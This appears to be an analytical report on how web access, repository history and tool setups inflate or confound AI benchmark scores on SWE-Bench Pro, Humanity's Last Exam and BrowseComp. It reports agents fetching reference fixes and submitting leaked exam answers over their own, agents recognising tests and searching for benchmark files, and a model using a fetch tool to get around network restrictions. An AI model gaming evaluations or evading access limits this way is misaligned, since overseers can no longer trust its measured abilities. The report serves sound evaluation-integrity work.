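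How often agents look up fixes varies widely between models, even among Claude models. Before Liu and Han closed the network for their SWE-bench Verified runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the reference fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had done so in 4 of 445. Both Claude models are newer than Opus 4.8, which looked up many fixes in Cursor's tests.

Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The 25-point difference cannot be taken as the amount of score inflation, because the two groups contain different tasks and different mixes of models, and nobody reran the first group with the network closed. Liu and Han discarded the scores from these runs, which was the safer choice.

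The effect of leftover history on a score can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. AWS added an instruction telling four Qwen models to consult the project's history before editing any file. With history present, Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% with the ordinary prompt, 1.7 points above its sealed score, and 66.8% with the added instruction, 17.1 points above its sealed score. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scored only 3.7 points above its sealed score with the same instruction.

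Reading the actual fixes probably explains most of that 17.1-point gap, because AWS estimates that the leak accounts for 23 points of the model's score under the instruction. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since old commits can help a programmer understand the code, and AWS reports no run that combined the instruction with a cleaned history. An evaluator could turn a negligible leak into a large one by adding an innocent-sounding line about checking the history.

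Harnesses also complicate comparisons, because they change scores even when the access conditions are similar. On SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety got 56.7% from Opus 4.6 with the old history hidden and GitHub blocked, while AWS got 50.6% with the history removed and no network. That 6-point difference is nearly as large as the effect of the history in AWS's own runs. Anyone who compared AWS's open-history score of 57.5% with the Center's 56.7% would conclude that the leak barely mattered, and comparing the Center's score with Anthropic's published 53.4% would suggest that closing the leak raises scores.

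For some models, the choice of harness affects scores more than the leak does. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in the Center's terminal-only harness and 52.1% in OpenAI's Codex, a difference of 14.7 points. Sealing lowered Opus 4.8's score by slightly less than that in Cursor's runs. Such large harness effects aren't universal. Liu and Han found much smaller ones on SWE-bench Verified, where eight of twelve differences were bounded within 5 points. Evaluators still need to hold the harness fixed, because they can't know in advance which models it will affect.

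Opus 4.8's scores on SWE-Bench Pro show how much one model's results can differ on the same benchmark. Cursor measured 87.1% with the web and history open and 73.0% with both sealed, while AWS measured 68.5% with the history present but the network off. AWS's score was 4.5 points below Cursor's sealed score, even though leftover history could leak answers to AWS's agent but not to Cursor's sealed one.

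Open access can add little to the score of an agent that already solves nearly every task. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks with the network closed, so open access could have added at most 0.6 points. With the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. The repairs to the tasks may also have reduced searching, because they made the instructions clearer and agents in Gui's experiment mostly looked for fixes when they were stuck. Dan and colleagues did not run Opus 5 with an open network on the original tasks, so the model, the harness and the repairs could each explain part of the low contact rate.

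### Why 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 is not a 20-point gain

Opus 5 scored 79.5% in AWS's runs on the original 731 tasks, close to the 79.2% that Anthropic published. It scored 99.4% on V2, even though V2 has a closed network and no later history. These restrictions are unlikely to raise scores, so most of the increase must come from other changes between the two versions.

Dan and colleagues dropped 89 tasks and made specific repairs to another 391. The remaining 251 received only general grading improvements. Correct solutions had been failing many of the original tasks. In 141 of the repaired or dropped tasks, the main defect was that the hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned. In 247, it was a fault in the grader or the environment.

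One task asked agents to list installed Mac applications, and the hidden test expected the name "Sample" where the instructions led agents to return "Sample.app". No agent setup solved it on the original benchmark, but all five systems the paper reports for this task solved it after the repair added the missing detail. On other tasks, the original grader could not apply its tests if the agent had edited a particular kind of supporting file. The models Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this problem on the original benchmark and none on V2.

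By a rough calculation, dropping bad tasks cannot explain the whole rise. AWS's 79.5% corresponds to about 581 solved tasks. Even if Opus 5 had failed all 89 tasks that Dan and colleagues later dropped, 581 out of the remaining 642 would be only 90.6%. At least 8.8 of the 19.9 points must therefore come from repaired tasks, better grading, or differences in harness, effort and luck. If removing the history lowered the score, these other causes must account for even more.

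The way Dan and colleagues found defects might also slightly favor Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. One of their two audits ran both models on every task and looked for failures caused by the task itself, so a defect that affected either model was more likely to be noticed than one that affected only, say, Gemini. The effect is probably small, because engineers checked every flag and a final review covered the whole set. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 95.5%, also scores below four systems that this audit did not run.

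V2 scores are useful for comparisons with each other. The eleven systems in the main results score from 87.2% to 99.4%, all with the network closed. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 (99.1%) differ by two tasks, well within the margin of error. Lower in the ranking, a set of 51 hard tasks separates systems that look similar overall. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 2 points apart on the full benchmark but score 90.2% and 58.8% on the hard tasks. To compare any of these systems with an older SWE-Bench Pro result, an evaluator would have to run the older model on V2 too.

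## What does "with tools" mean on Humanity's Last Exam?

Developers usually label their scores on Humanity's Last Exam "no tools" or "with tools". "No tools" means the model answers from what it learned in training, which is close to how Phan and colleagues first ran the exam. "With tools" has no fixed meaning. It can include web search, opening pages, running code, and a budget of one to three million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

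The exam's designers tried to prevent search from helping models. When they settled on the final 2,500 questions in April 2025, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but not without it. They then checked each one by hand and removed those with answers that were easy to find online, according to Scale AI's leaderboard page for the exam. This filter could catch only questions that an early-2025 search model answered correctly, so a question that remained may still be manageable for an agent that can read dozens of papers and check its result with a program.

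Han and colleagues explain that developers gave the exam to search agents anyway because at first nobody had built a benchmark for such agents. By August 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the best score without tools, 25.4%, among models with a public programming interface. Google had reported 34.8% for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which did not yet have a public interface. The best score with web search was 50.7%, from Grok 4 Heavy. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) later gave 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, as the highest score as of February 12, 2026. That can only be right if it excludes scores with tools, since Grok 4 Heavy had already scored higher with web search.

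### What the label covers

Anthropic documents its setup in the most detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists four tools: web search, web fetch (which opens a page), code execution, and programmatic tool calling (which lets the model call its tools from a program it writes). Anthropic capped total tokens at 1 million and turned off context compaction, which condenses earlier work in the harness so the model can continue past its normal memory limit.

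An older model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the same four tools but a much larger token budget. An online summary of its system card reports a limit of 3 million tokens, with compaction every 50,000.

For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic went back to 1 million tokens and limited the fetch tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results or links on pages the model had read. Internal tests had shown that a model could use the earlier version to get around its network restrictions.

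| Model | Tools | Token limit | Controls on leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Search, fetch, code, programmatic calls | 3 million, with compaction | Blocklist, transcript review |
| Claude Opus 5 | Search, fetch, code, programmatic calls | 1 million, no compaction | Blocklist, transcript review |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same, with a restricted fetch tool | 1 million, no compaction | Longer blocklist, transcript review |
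| GPT-6 Astra | Not stated in the launch post | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score "w/ tools" without naming the tools. According to a general note, OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting and runs its models in a research environment or through its public interface. The note doesn't specify whether Astra could search the web, though it probably could.

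DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro-0813 doesn't describe its tool set either, according to the score-tracking site LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. LLM Reference's *HLE Pro Compute* lists the 57.2% score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro separately because the model used extra parallel computation as well as tools. The standard GPT-5.5 scored 52.2% with tools, so a GPT-5.5 score labeled only "with tools" could differ by five points depending on the version tested.

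Even Anthropic's descriptions don't name the search engine, which largely determines what an agent can find. They also don't state whether programs in the code sandbox could reach the internet, although the reason for restricting the fetch tool implies that Anthropic meant to prevent unrestricted web access from there.

### Scores with and without tools

The developers' own figures, as first published, show gains of between 4 and 17 points.

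| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 57.2 | – |

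The scores of the five best Claude models in this table span 4.6 points without tools and 1.1 points with them. On 2,500 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1 point, so the with-tools scores are too close to rank these five models.

Mythos 5 is 2.2 points ahead of Mythos Preview without tools and 0.2 points behind with them. The deficit is far too small to show that Mythos 5 is worse with tools, but its lead has disappeared. The token budget may be one reason. If Anthropic tested Mythos 5 under the 1-million-token cap it used for Opus 5 soon afterwards, Mythos Preview had a budget three times as large. Mythos 5 may also remember more facts, which Mythos Preview could look up when it had tools. In that case, both scores are right, and Mythos 5 has a real advantage that matters mostly when it works without the web.

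DeepSeek's model shows a much larger change. Without tools, it trails Opus 4.8 by 7.1 points and is close to GPT-5.5. With tools, it beats Opus 4.8 by 2.1 points and GPT-5.5 by 7.8. The model may be unusually good at research, or DeepSeek may have given it more tools or a bigger budget. It may also have found some of the exam's answers online. Without a description of the tool set and any blocking, a reader can't tell these explanations apart, so the 60.0% is poor evidence that DeepSeek's model is better with tools than Opus 4.8.

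### Different questions and refusals

Two no-tools scores may also come from different sets of questions, because some evaluators leave out the exam's questions with images. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part, and that full-exam scores are generally lower.

LLM Reference's *HLE No Tools* lists a score of 43.4% directly above GPT-5.5's 41.4%, but according to a note, the higher score covers only the 2,158 text-only questions. The model answered about 937 of these correctly. If it got none of the 342 image questions right, it would score 37.5% on the full exam. It would need about 29% on the image questions to match GPT-5.5. Leaving them out may therefore have changed which model ranks higher, even though neither used tools.

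Safety refusals also affect some scores. Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards that can pass a question to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Opus 4.8 received about 8% of the tasks in its overall index this way. Most were science questions, including some from this exam. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the exam's questions in the firm's tests and scored 53%. The safeguards probably also explain much of the 2.5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in Anthropic's no-tools results.

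### How much leaked answers added in 2025

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI were the first to measure leaked answers on the exam. They ran three Perplexity search agents and logged every source the agents retrieved. They then used a simple text match to flag any question for which an agent had retrieved a copy of the exam from Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site.

The three agents did this on 3.36% to 3.44% of questions, or 80 to 86 questions each. In one example, an agent worked out its own answer, found the reference answer in a copy that another user had uploaded, and submitted the reference answer instead.

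Accuracy was higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for one agent, Sonar Pro, and by 20 points for another, Sonar Deep Research. The flagged questions might have been easier anyway, so to measure the effect of the leak, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%.

The effect on the whole exam is much smaller because the leak touched so few questions. If the 15% is a drop in percentage points, then

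change in total score = 0.0336 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

For Sonar Pro, that means about 13 of the 84 flagged questions changed from right to wrong. The agent had either failed the others even with the copy or still answered them correctly without it. If the 15% is a relative drop, the effect on the total is even smaller.

Half a point could change the order of the leading Claude models, whose scores with tools are a few tenths of a point apart, but it is too small to explain the gains in the table above. However, the estimate covers only one site and one company's agents. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what those companies' agents would find today.

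The study's other runs suggest that Hugging Face accounted for only part of the leak. Turning search off cut Sonar Deep Research's score to roughly a third, while blocking Hugging Face lowered it only modestly. Limiting search to pages dated before the exam's release clearly lowered the agent's score, but it remained well above the no-search result.

Most of the benefit of search thus seems to have come from material that existed before the exam, which is what a researcher would use. The additional benefit from newer pages could come from papers and blog posts that reproduce exam questions, from new research that happens to answer a question, or both. The date filter can't distinguish between them.

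The same study shows that a leaked answer doesn't always raise a score. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agents found copies of 2% to 4% of the questions, but their overall accuracy barely changed under any of the search restrictions. Han and colleagues conclude that the models could answer most GPQA questions from their own knowledge. Leaked answers can raise scores more on Humanity's Last Exam because models still fail a large share of its questions.

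### Anthropic's blocklist and regrading

Anthropic uses two defences on this exam. The first is a blocklist for both the search and fetch tools. The Opus 5 version contains 54 text patterns, and the harness blocks any address that includes one of them.

Some patterns block whole sites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI's site, and several homework-help services. Others block a single paper, code repository or social media post, and one blocks part of the shopping site AliExpress. Anthropic doesn't explain individual entries, but entries this specific look like the result of finding leaks one at a time.

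The printed list for Fable 5.1 has 73 entries. It adds many sites that could serve a blocked page under another address, such as mirrors of Hugging Face, web archives, a translation service and code-search sites. But it omits the preprint of the exam's own paper and the exam's main code repository, both of which the earlier list blocked. An agent could open them again unless Anthropic blocks them by some other rule.

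The second defence is a transcript audit. Opus 4.8 reviewed every Opus 5 transcript and flagged runs that seemed to have taken an answer from a source specific to the exam. Anthropic then marked the confirmed cases as wrong. This rule still allows an agent to find the answer in the original scientific article behind a question, which is ordinary research.

On February 17, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection flagged three cases that the first review had missed. Three of the 2,500 questions are worth 0.12 points, which fits the change.

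The correction is also weak evidence about leakage in general, because it covers only the cases that the blocklist missed. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged transcripts or the reviewing model's error rate. Publishing the number of answers changed to wrong would take little effort and would let readers see how much the blocklist had missed.

Marking every retrieved answer wrong can overcorrect here, as it does on coding benchmarks. Suppose an agent retrieves the answers to 84 questions, 50 of which it could have solved without help. Counting all 84 as correct makes its score 1.4 points too high, while counting them all as wrong makes it 2.0 points too low. The bias is negligible when there are only a few such cases, as in the Opus 4.6 correction, so regrading works best after a blocklist has removed most of the leaks.

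### Why OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 63.6%

OpenAI's September 2026 launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives Opus 5 a with-tools score of 63.6%, although Anthropic had published 64.7% in July. OpenAI doesn't name its source for this row, but the number almost certainly comes from Anthropic's later system card for Fable 5.1. That card lists Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, Fable 5 at 63.8% and Opus 5 at 63.6%, all of which match OpenAI's table. OpenAI also cites that card in a footnote about Claude's scores on another benchmark.

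So OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic's newest figure. Anthropic doesn't explain why it had changed.

| Model and system card | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July card | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| Opus 5, Fable 5.1 card | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Fable 5, July card | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 card | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |

The gain from tools shrank by 1.4 points for both models, as one would expect if Anthropic had rerun them with the restricted fetch tool and the longer blocklist. But access rules can't explain why the no-tools scores also changed, by as much as 1.3 points for Fable 5. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a difference in grading, the treatment of refusals, or chance.

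Luck alone probably doesn't explain the 1.1-point drop in Opus 5's with-tools score. Anthropic normally averages five runs. If a fifth of the questions changed result from one run to the next, which is a guess, the difference between two such averages would have a margin of error of about ±0.8 points. Tighter access may reasonably explain part of the drop, but Anthropic would have to publish the conditions of the second set of runs to confirm whether it did.

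GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% is below both the old and new figures for Opus 5, so the revision doesn't change which model ranks higher in OpenAI's table. It narrows the gap from 7.5 points to 6.4. Neither gap can be attributed to the models alone, because OpenAI doesn't say which tools Astra had.

### Separating research from leakage

Tools can raise a score on this exam for legitimate reasons. Running code lets a model do long calculations and check its own work, which can help a great deal even without the web. On Chartography, a chart-reading test, Opus 5's score rose from 29.6% to 83.0% when Anthropic gave it a sandbox with standard software and an image-cropping tool. That test suits such tools unusually well, but Humanity's Last Exam also has several hundred questions with images and many others that need calculation.

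How much tools help depends heavily on the task. On ArXivMath, a June 2026 set of research-level mathematics problems, tools raised Opus 5's score only from 90.8% to 91.3%, though the high score without tools left little room for improvement.

Web search can legitimately help too, by finding an obscure fact or a method that the model must then apply. Copying a reference answer also raises the score, but it gives no evidence of whether the model could answer a new question. To measure these contributions separately, an evaluator could run the same model four times with the same token budget, prompt and grader.

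| Run | Access conditions | What the change from the previous run measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tools | – |
| 2 | Code execution, no network | Calculation and checking |
| 3 | Code, plus the web with a blocklist | Research, plus leaks from pages not on the list |
| 4 | Code, plus the whole web | Answers copied from blocked pages, plus legitimate use of those pages |

Anthropic publishes results for the first and third kinds of run, with regrading applied to the third. The 8.4-point gain for Opus 5 therefore reflects both calculation and research, and probably a little leakage that the blocklist and regrading missed. Measuring how many points of leakage the blocklist prevented would require the fourth kind of run.

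Even the difference between the third and fourth runs would not measure leakage alone. A blocklist that excludes all of Hugging Face also removes model documentation and scientific datasets unrelated to the exam, and the homework sites contain ordinary explanations as well as answers. An evaluator could estimate how much of the difference is leakage by reading the transcripts of the questions that the agent solved only in the fourth run. If most showed the agent opening a copy of the exam, the difference would be mainly leakage.

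One run of each kind would probably not be enough to detect a difference of half a point, as in the Perplexity study. If a fifth of the questions again changed result by chance, the margin of error for a single pair of runs would be about ±1.8 points, and reducing it to half a point would take around 12 runs of each kind. Running only the questions for which an agent had found a leaked copy, as Han and colleagues did, takes much less computation. The evaluator can then multiply the drop on those questions by their share of the exam to estimate the effect on the total score.

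## How can browsing benchmarks be compared when web access is the task?

BrowseComp tests how well an agent finds facts on the web, so an evaluator can't block web access and still measure the intended skill, as they could with a coding benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus correctly without a search tool and 59.9% with Google's search interface. The score without search reflects what the model could remember or guess, and is a poor measure of how well it searches.

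Browsing benchmarks require an open web, so two scores are comparable only if both agents searched much the same web. That depends on the date of the run, the search engine, the blocklist, and how much of each page the agent's tools let it read. Chen and colleagues point out that a question can become easier or harder as pages appear, change and vanish. Search companies also keep their ranking methods secret and can change them at any time. Rerunning the same model in the same harness a year later may therefore give a different score.

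Gemini 3.1 Pro has two BrowseComp scores that are about 19 points apart. Google reported 85.9% for a setup with search, browsing and Python, according to the *BrowseComp* page of the score tracker Steel.dev. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, measured 67.0% with the same harness it used for every model. That harness used one search service, stopped the agent after 250 steps, and did not condense earlier work to free up memory. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, so the gap doesn't show how much the choice of search engine mattered.

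### Anthropic's corrections for Opus 4.6

Anthropic first reported 83.97% on BrowseComp for Claude Opus 4.6 working as a single agent, with search, page fetching, code execution and up to 10 million tokens per question. A setup in which one coordinating agent handed the research to several others scored 86.81%. In March 2026, the company lowered both scores after better detection flagged more "unintended solutions". It made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

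| Model and setup | First score (%) | Answers flagged | What Anthropic did | Revised score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97 | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.73 |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81 | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran; 8 still correct | 86.57 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72 | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.01 |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62 | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran; 5 still correct | 82.07 |

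Both Opus scores fell by 0.24 points, or three of the 1,266 questions, but the match is a coincidence. If Anthropic had marked all 11 flagged answers wrong in the second setup, as it did in the first, the score would have been 85.94%, and the advantage of using several agents would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

Rerunning flagged questions is a better rule than marking their answers wrong. Across the two models, 13 of the 22 rerun questions were still answered correctly without the leak, so marking all 22 wrong would have removed more deserved credit than undeserved credit. Marking answers wrong takes less work, though, and with only three flagged answers the error is at most 0.24 points.

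The choice of rule can still matter when scores are close. Steel.dev lists Kimi K3 at 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, a difference of about five questions. For the Opus 4.6 run with 11 flagged answers, the choice of rule changed the score by eight questions.

Anthropic's changelog links to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test, but doesn't describe what Opus 4.6 did in the flagged runs. BrowseComp questions may be easy to recognize because they combine many odd conditions that lead to one short answer. An agent that recognizes the format could stop looking for the facts and instead search for the benchmark's files, or for papers that quote its questions.

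Blocking such pages works only for copies the evaluator knows about. Anthropic had to extend its blocklist before the reruns, so the original list had missed some. The system card prints the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam but not the one for BrowseComp, so another evaluator can't reproduce the conditions of the revised score.

### How often research agents find leaked answers

The most detailed study of this kind of leak, by Wang and colleagues, covered six sets of medical questions, one of them 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but not BrowseComp. Medical exam questions are a hard case because study sites and forums copy them widely. Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches and page visits are fully visible.

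The study used a different method to detect each of its three grades of leakage. In the mildest, a search returns pages that point to the benchmark. The researchers detected this by matching web addresses against a list of dataset hosts, exam sites and benchmark names. To find pages with the question's wording, they measured the longest run of text shared by the page and the question, as a fraction of the question's length. A language model then judged whether the page also gave the answer. On one benchmark, the model caught 83.3% of the cases that people had identified, with no false positives.

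The agent found the question and answer together for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. The share was 8% for the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and between 1% and 3% for the other four sets.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, and that the effect was largest on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no benchmark-related address turned up (20.8%). But those 77 may have been harder than the rest.

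Leaked answers can't explain the whole gap either. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2.0 points. The other 2 points would have to come from pages that merely pointed to the benchmark or repeated a question, and the study found no consistent benefit from either.

A similar estimate is possible for MedMCQA. The agent got about 95% of the questions with leaked answers right, against about 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, then

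points added = 0.24 × (95 − 85) ≈ 2.4

A leak that affected a quarter of the questions probably added only a few points, because the agent could already answer most of them. The effect would be larger if the leaked questions were harder than average.

Google's Gemini Deep Research is a starker example. It opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score.

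Another agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers on the same 100 questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, rather than the general web. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, its leak rate was 78%. The leak rate of a search engine can therefore differ greatly between benchmarks.

### Fixing the documents

Chen and colleagues built the fixed document collection for BrowseComp-Plus by giving OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asking it to find web pages that supported every clue. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer the question, and looked for replacements when they weren't. The researchers made the right pages hard to find by breaking each question into about seven simpler searches and adding the pages Google returned.

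A retriever is the program that picks documents for a query. Because the documents stay the same, an evaluator can change the model and keep the retriever, or do the reverse. Chen and colleagues compared several retrievers, including BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares meanings. These are some of the scores.

| Model | No search (%) | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
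|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

Replacing BM25 with the better, neural retriever added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled the scores of both Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with BM25 but trailed it by 8.1 with the neural retriever, and both gaps are larger than chance would normally produce on 830 questions. If two developers test their models on the live web with different search engines, the difference in engines alone could determine which model scores higher.

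Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the documents. Given all the supporting pages, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25.

Access conditions can differ even when the document collection is fixed. The standard search tool shows the agent only the first 512 tokens of each document. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score with the neural retriever from 35.4% to 43.6%. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) removes the retriever and lets the agent search the files directly with terminal tools. Two BrowseComp-Plus scores are therefore comparable only if the retriever and reading tools also match.

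This control makes the benchmark less realistic. The collection holds only text, so an agent never has to deal with interactive pages, videos or awkward PDFs. The selection of supporting pages also started from o3's suggestions, which may favor pages that o3 finds easily. The benchmark also dropped 436 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions because o3 found no evidence, a page would not download, or a question failed the annotators' checks. A BrowseComp-Plus score therefore doesn't estimate a score on the full BrowseComp.

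The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added millions of general web pages. By their counts, this expanded the collection from 100,195 documents to 9.77 million, about 97 times its original size, although they describe it as about 10 times larger.

With the larger collection, the score of a small model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The researchers emphasize that the neural retriever stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The small collection may therefore exaggerate the benefit of a better retriever. The only other agent in this test was about as weak, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with GPT-5.

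### Answers known before the search

Fixing the documents doesn't control for what a model already knows. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have trained on BrowseComp, because they answered far more questions without search than the other models did. *LiveBrowseComp* instead suggests that models now know enough about the world to answer many of the questions without having seen them in training. A score without tools doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way the agent already knows some of the answers before it searches.

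Models differ in how much of their BrowseComp score depends on search. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Search added 28.5 points, bringing the total to 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 20.4% without tools, but search added 49.4 points, bringing its total to 69.8%. These totals make the models look like similar search agents, although MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many questions without tools.

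LiveBrowseComp is a set of 335 questions designed to remove this advantage. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and the authors excluded widely reported events that a model might have learned late in training. Reviewers discarded a question if they could replace all the recent evidence with older pages, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

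Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, all 11 scored far lower than on BrowseComp. The table shows seven of them, with each score averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
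| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

*LiveBrowseComp* reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points. Scores for nine of the 11 models fell within that range, by 27 to 36 points, but the two DeepSeek models had smaller drops.

The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. Human searchers who had not helped write them solved 31%, compared with 30% on BrowseComp, and took about as long. This is good evidence that much of the drop in the models' scores occurred because they could rely less on prior knowledge. That may not explain the whole drop, because every model used the same search service. If that service indexes obscure new pages poorly, this would also lower their LiveBrowseComp scores. Running a few of the models with a second search engine would help settle this.

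The paper also concludes that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance, which is too strong. The same three models lead both benchmarks, and the rank correlation is about 0.75. But some comparisons change a lot. DeepSeek v3.2 trails GLM-5.1 by 16.6 points on BrowseComp and leads it by 3.7 on LiveBrowseComp. With only 335 questions, the 3.7-point lead could be chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain why the 16.6-point deficit disappeared.

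Recent questions also make scores harder to compare over time. The questions are public, and the facts in the May 2026 version will gradually enter the training data of new models. A model from 2027 could therefore score higher on the same 335 questions without searching any better. Replacing the questions would restore the test, but the new scores would not be directly comparable with the old ones. Archived versions are available, so an evaluator can at least rerun two models on the same set.

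### What happens when the supporting documents are missing

A further experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* used the BrowseComp-Plus collection to test how agents combine memory and search. The researchers removed all answer-supporting documents from the search index, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones, so the agents could search as usual but could not find evidence for the right answer.

The models did much worse with the depleted index than without any tools, even though they could still answer from memory. Across six models, the average share of questions solved in at least one of four attempts fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with the depleted index. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from about a quarter of the questions to 2.3%.

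The paper's explanation is that agents mostly use search to confirm their own guesses, and lose direction when they find no confirmation. Transcripts from ordinary runs on the same collection partly support this. More than half of the agents' queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When an agent did retrieve a supporting document, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

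The instructions may account for part of the fall, though. Models without tools were instructed to make their best guess when uncertain and commit to it, while search agents were instructed by default to cross-check sources and note uncertainty. An agent that found no support and declined to guess would lose the point, even though a user might prefer no answer to a confident one without evidence. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by repeating the depleted-index runs with the same instruction to guess.

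An agent with a search tool may abandon answers it would have given from memory, so subtracting a model's score without tools from its score with tools doesn't give the share of questions it answered by searching. The same effect could distort a run with a broad blocklist, because if the list removes pages that legitimately support an answer, the agent may fail questions it could have answered without web access.

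## How do leaderboards and model reports mix access conditions?

Claude Opus 4.8 has three published scores on SWE-Bench Pro from two companies. Anthropic reports 69.2% in its system card, while Jain reports 87.1% for Cursor's open runs and 73.0% for its sealed runs. A leaderboard with one entry for this model and benchmark could show any of the three.

| Score (%) | Publisher | Effort | Harness | Network | Later history |
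|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.1 | Cursor | Max | Cursor's standard harness | Open | Present |
| 73.0 | Cursor | Max | The same, with access restricted | Package registries only | Removed |
| 69.2 | Anthropic | Max | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

All three scores come from the maximum effort setting, so effort doesn't explain the spread. (Anthropic's default is "high", two levels below the maximum.) The 14.1-point gap between Cursor's own two scores is the only one with a known cause, because Cursor changed nothing but the access conditions.

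Anthropic's score is 17.9 points below Cursor's open score and 3.8 points below Cursor's sealed score. Neither gap can be attributed to any particular cause, because the harness, prompt, environment images and access conditions may all have differed, and Anthropic averaged five attempts at each task.

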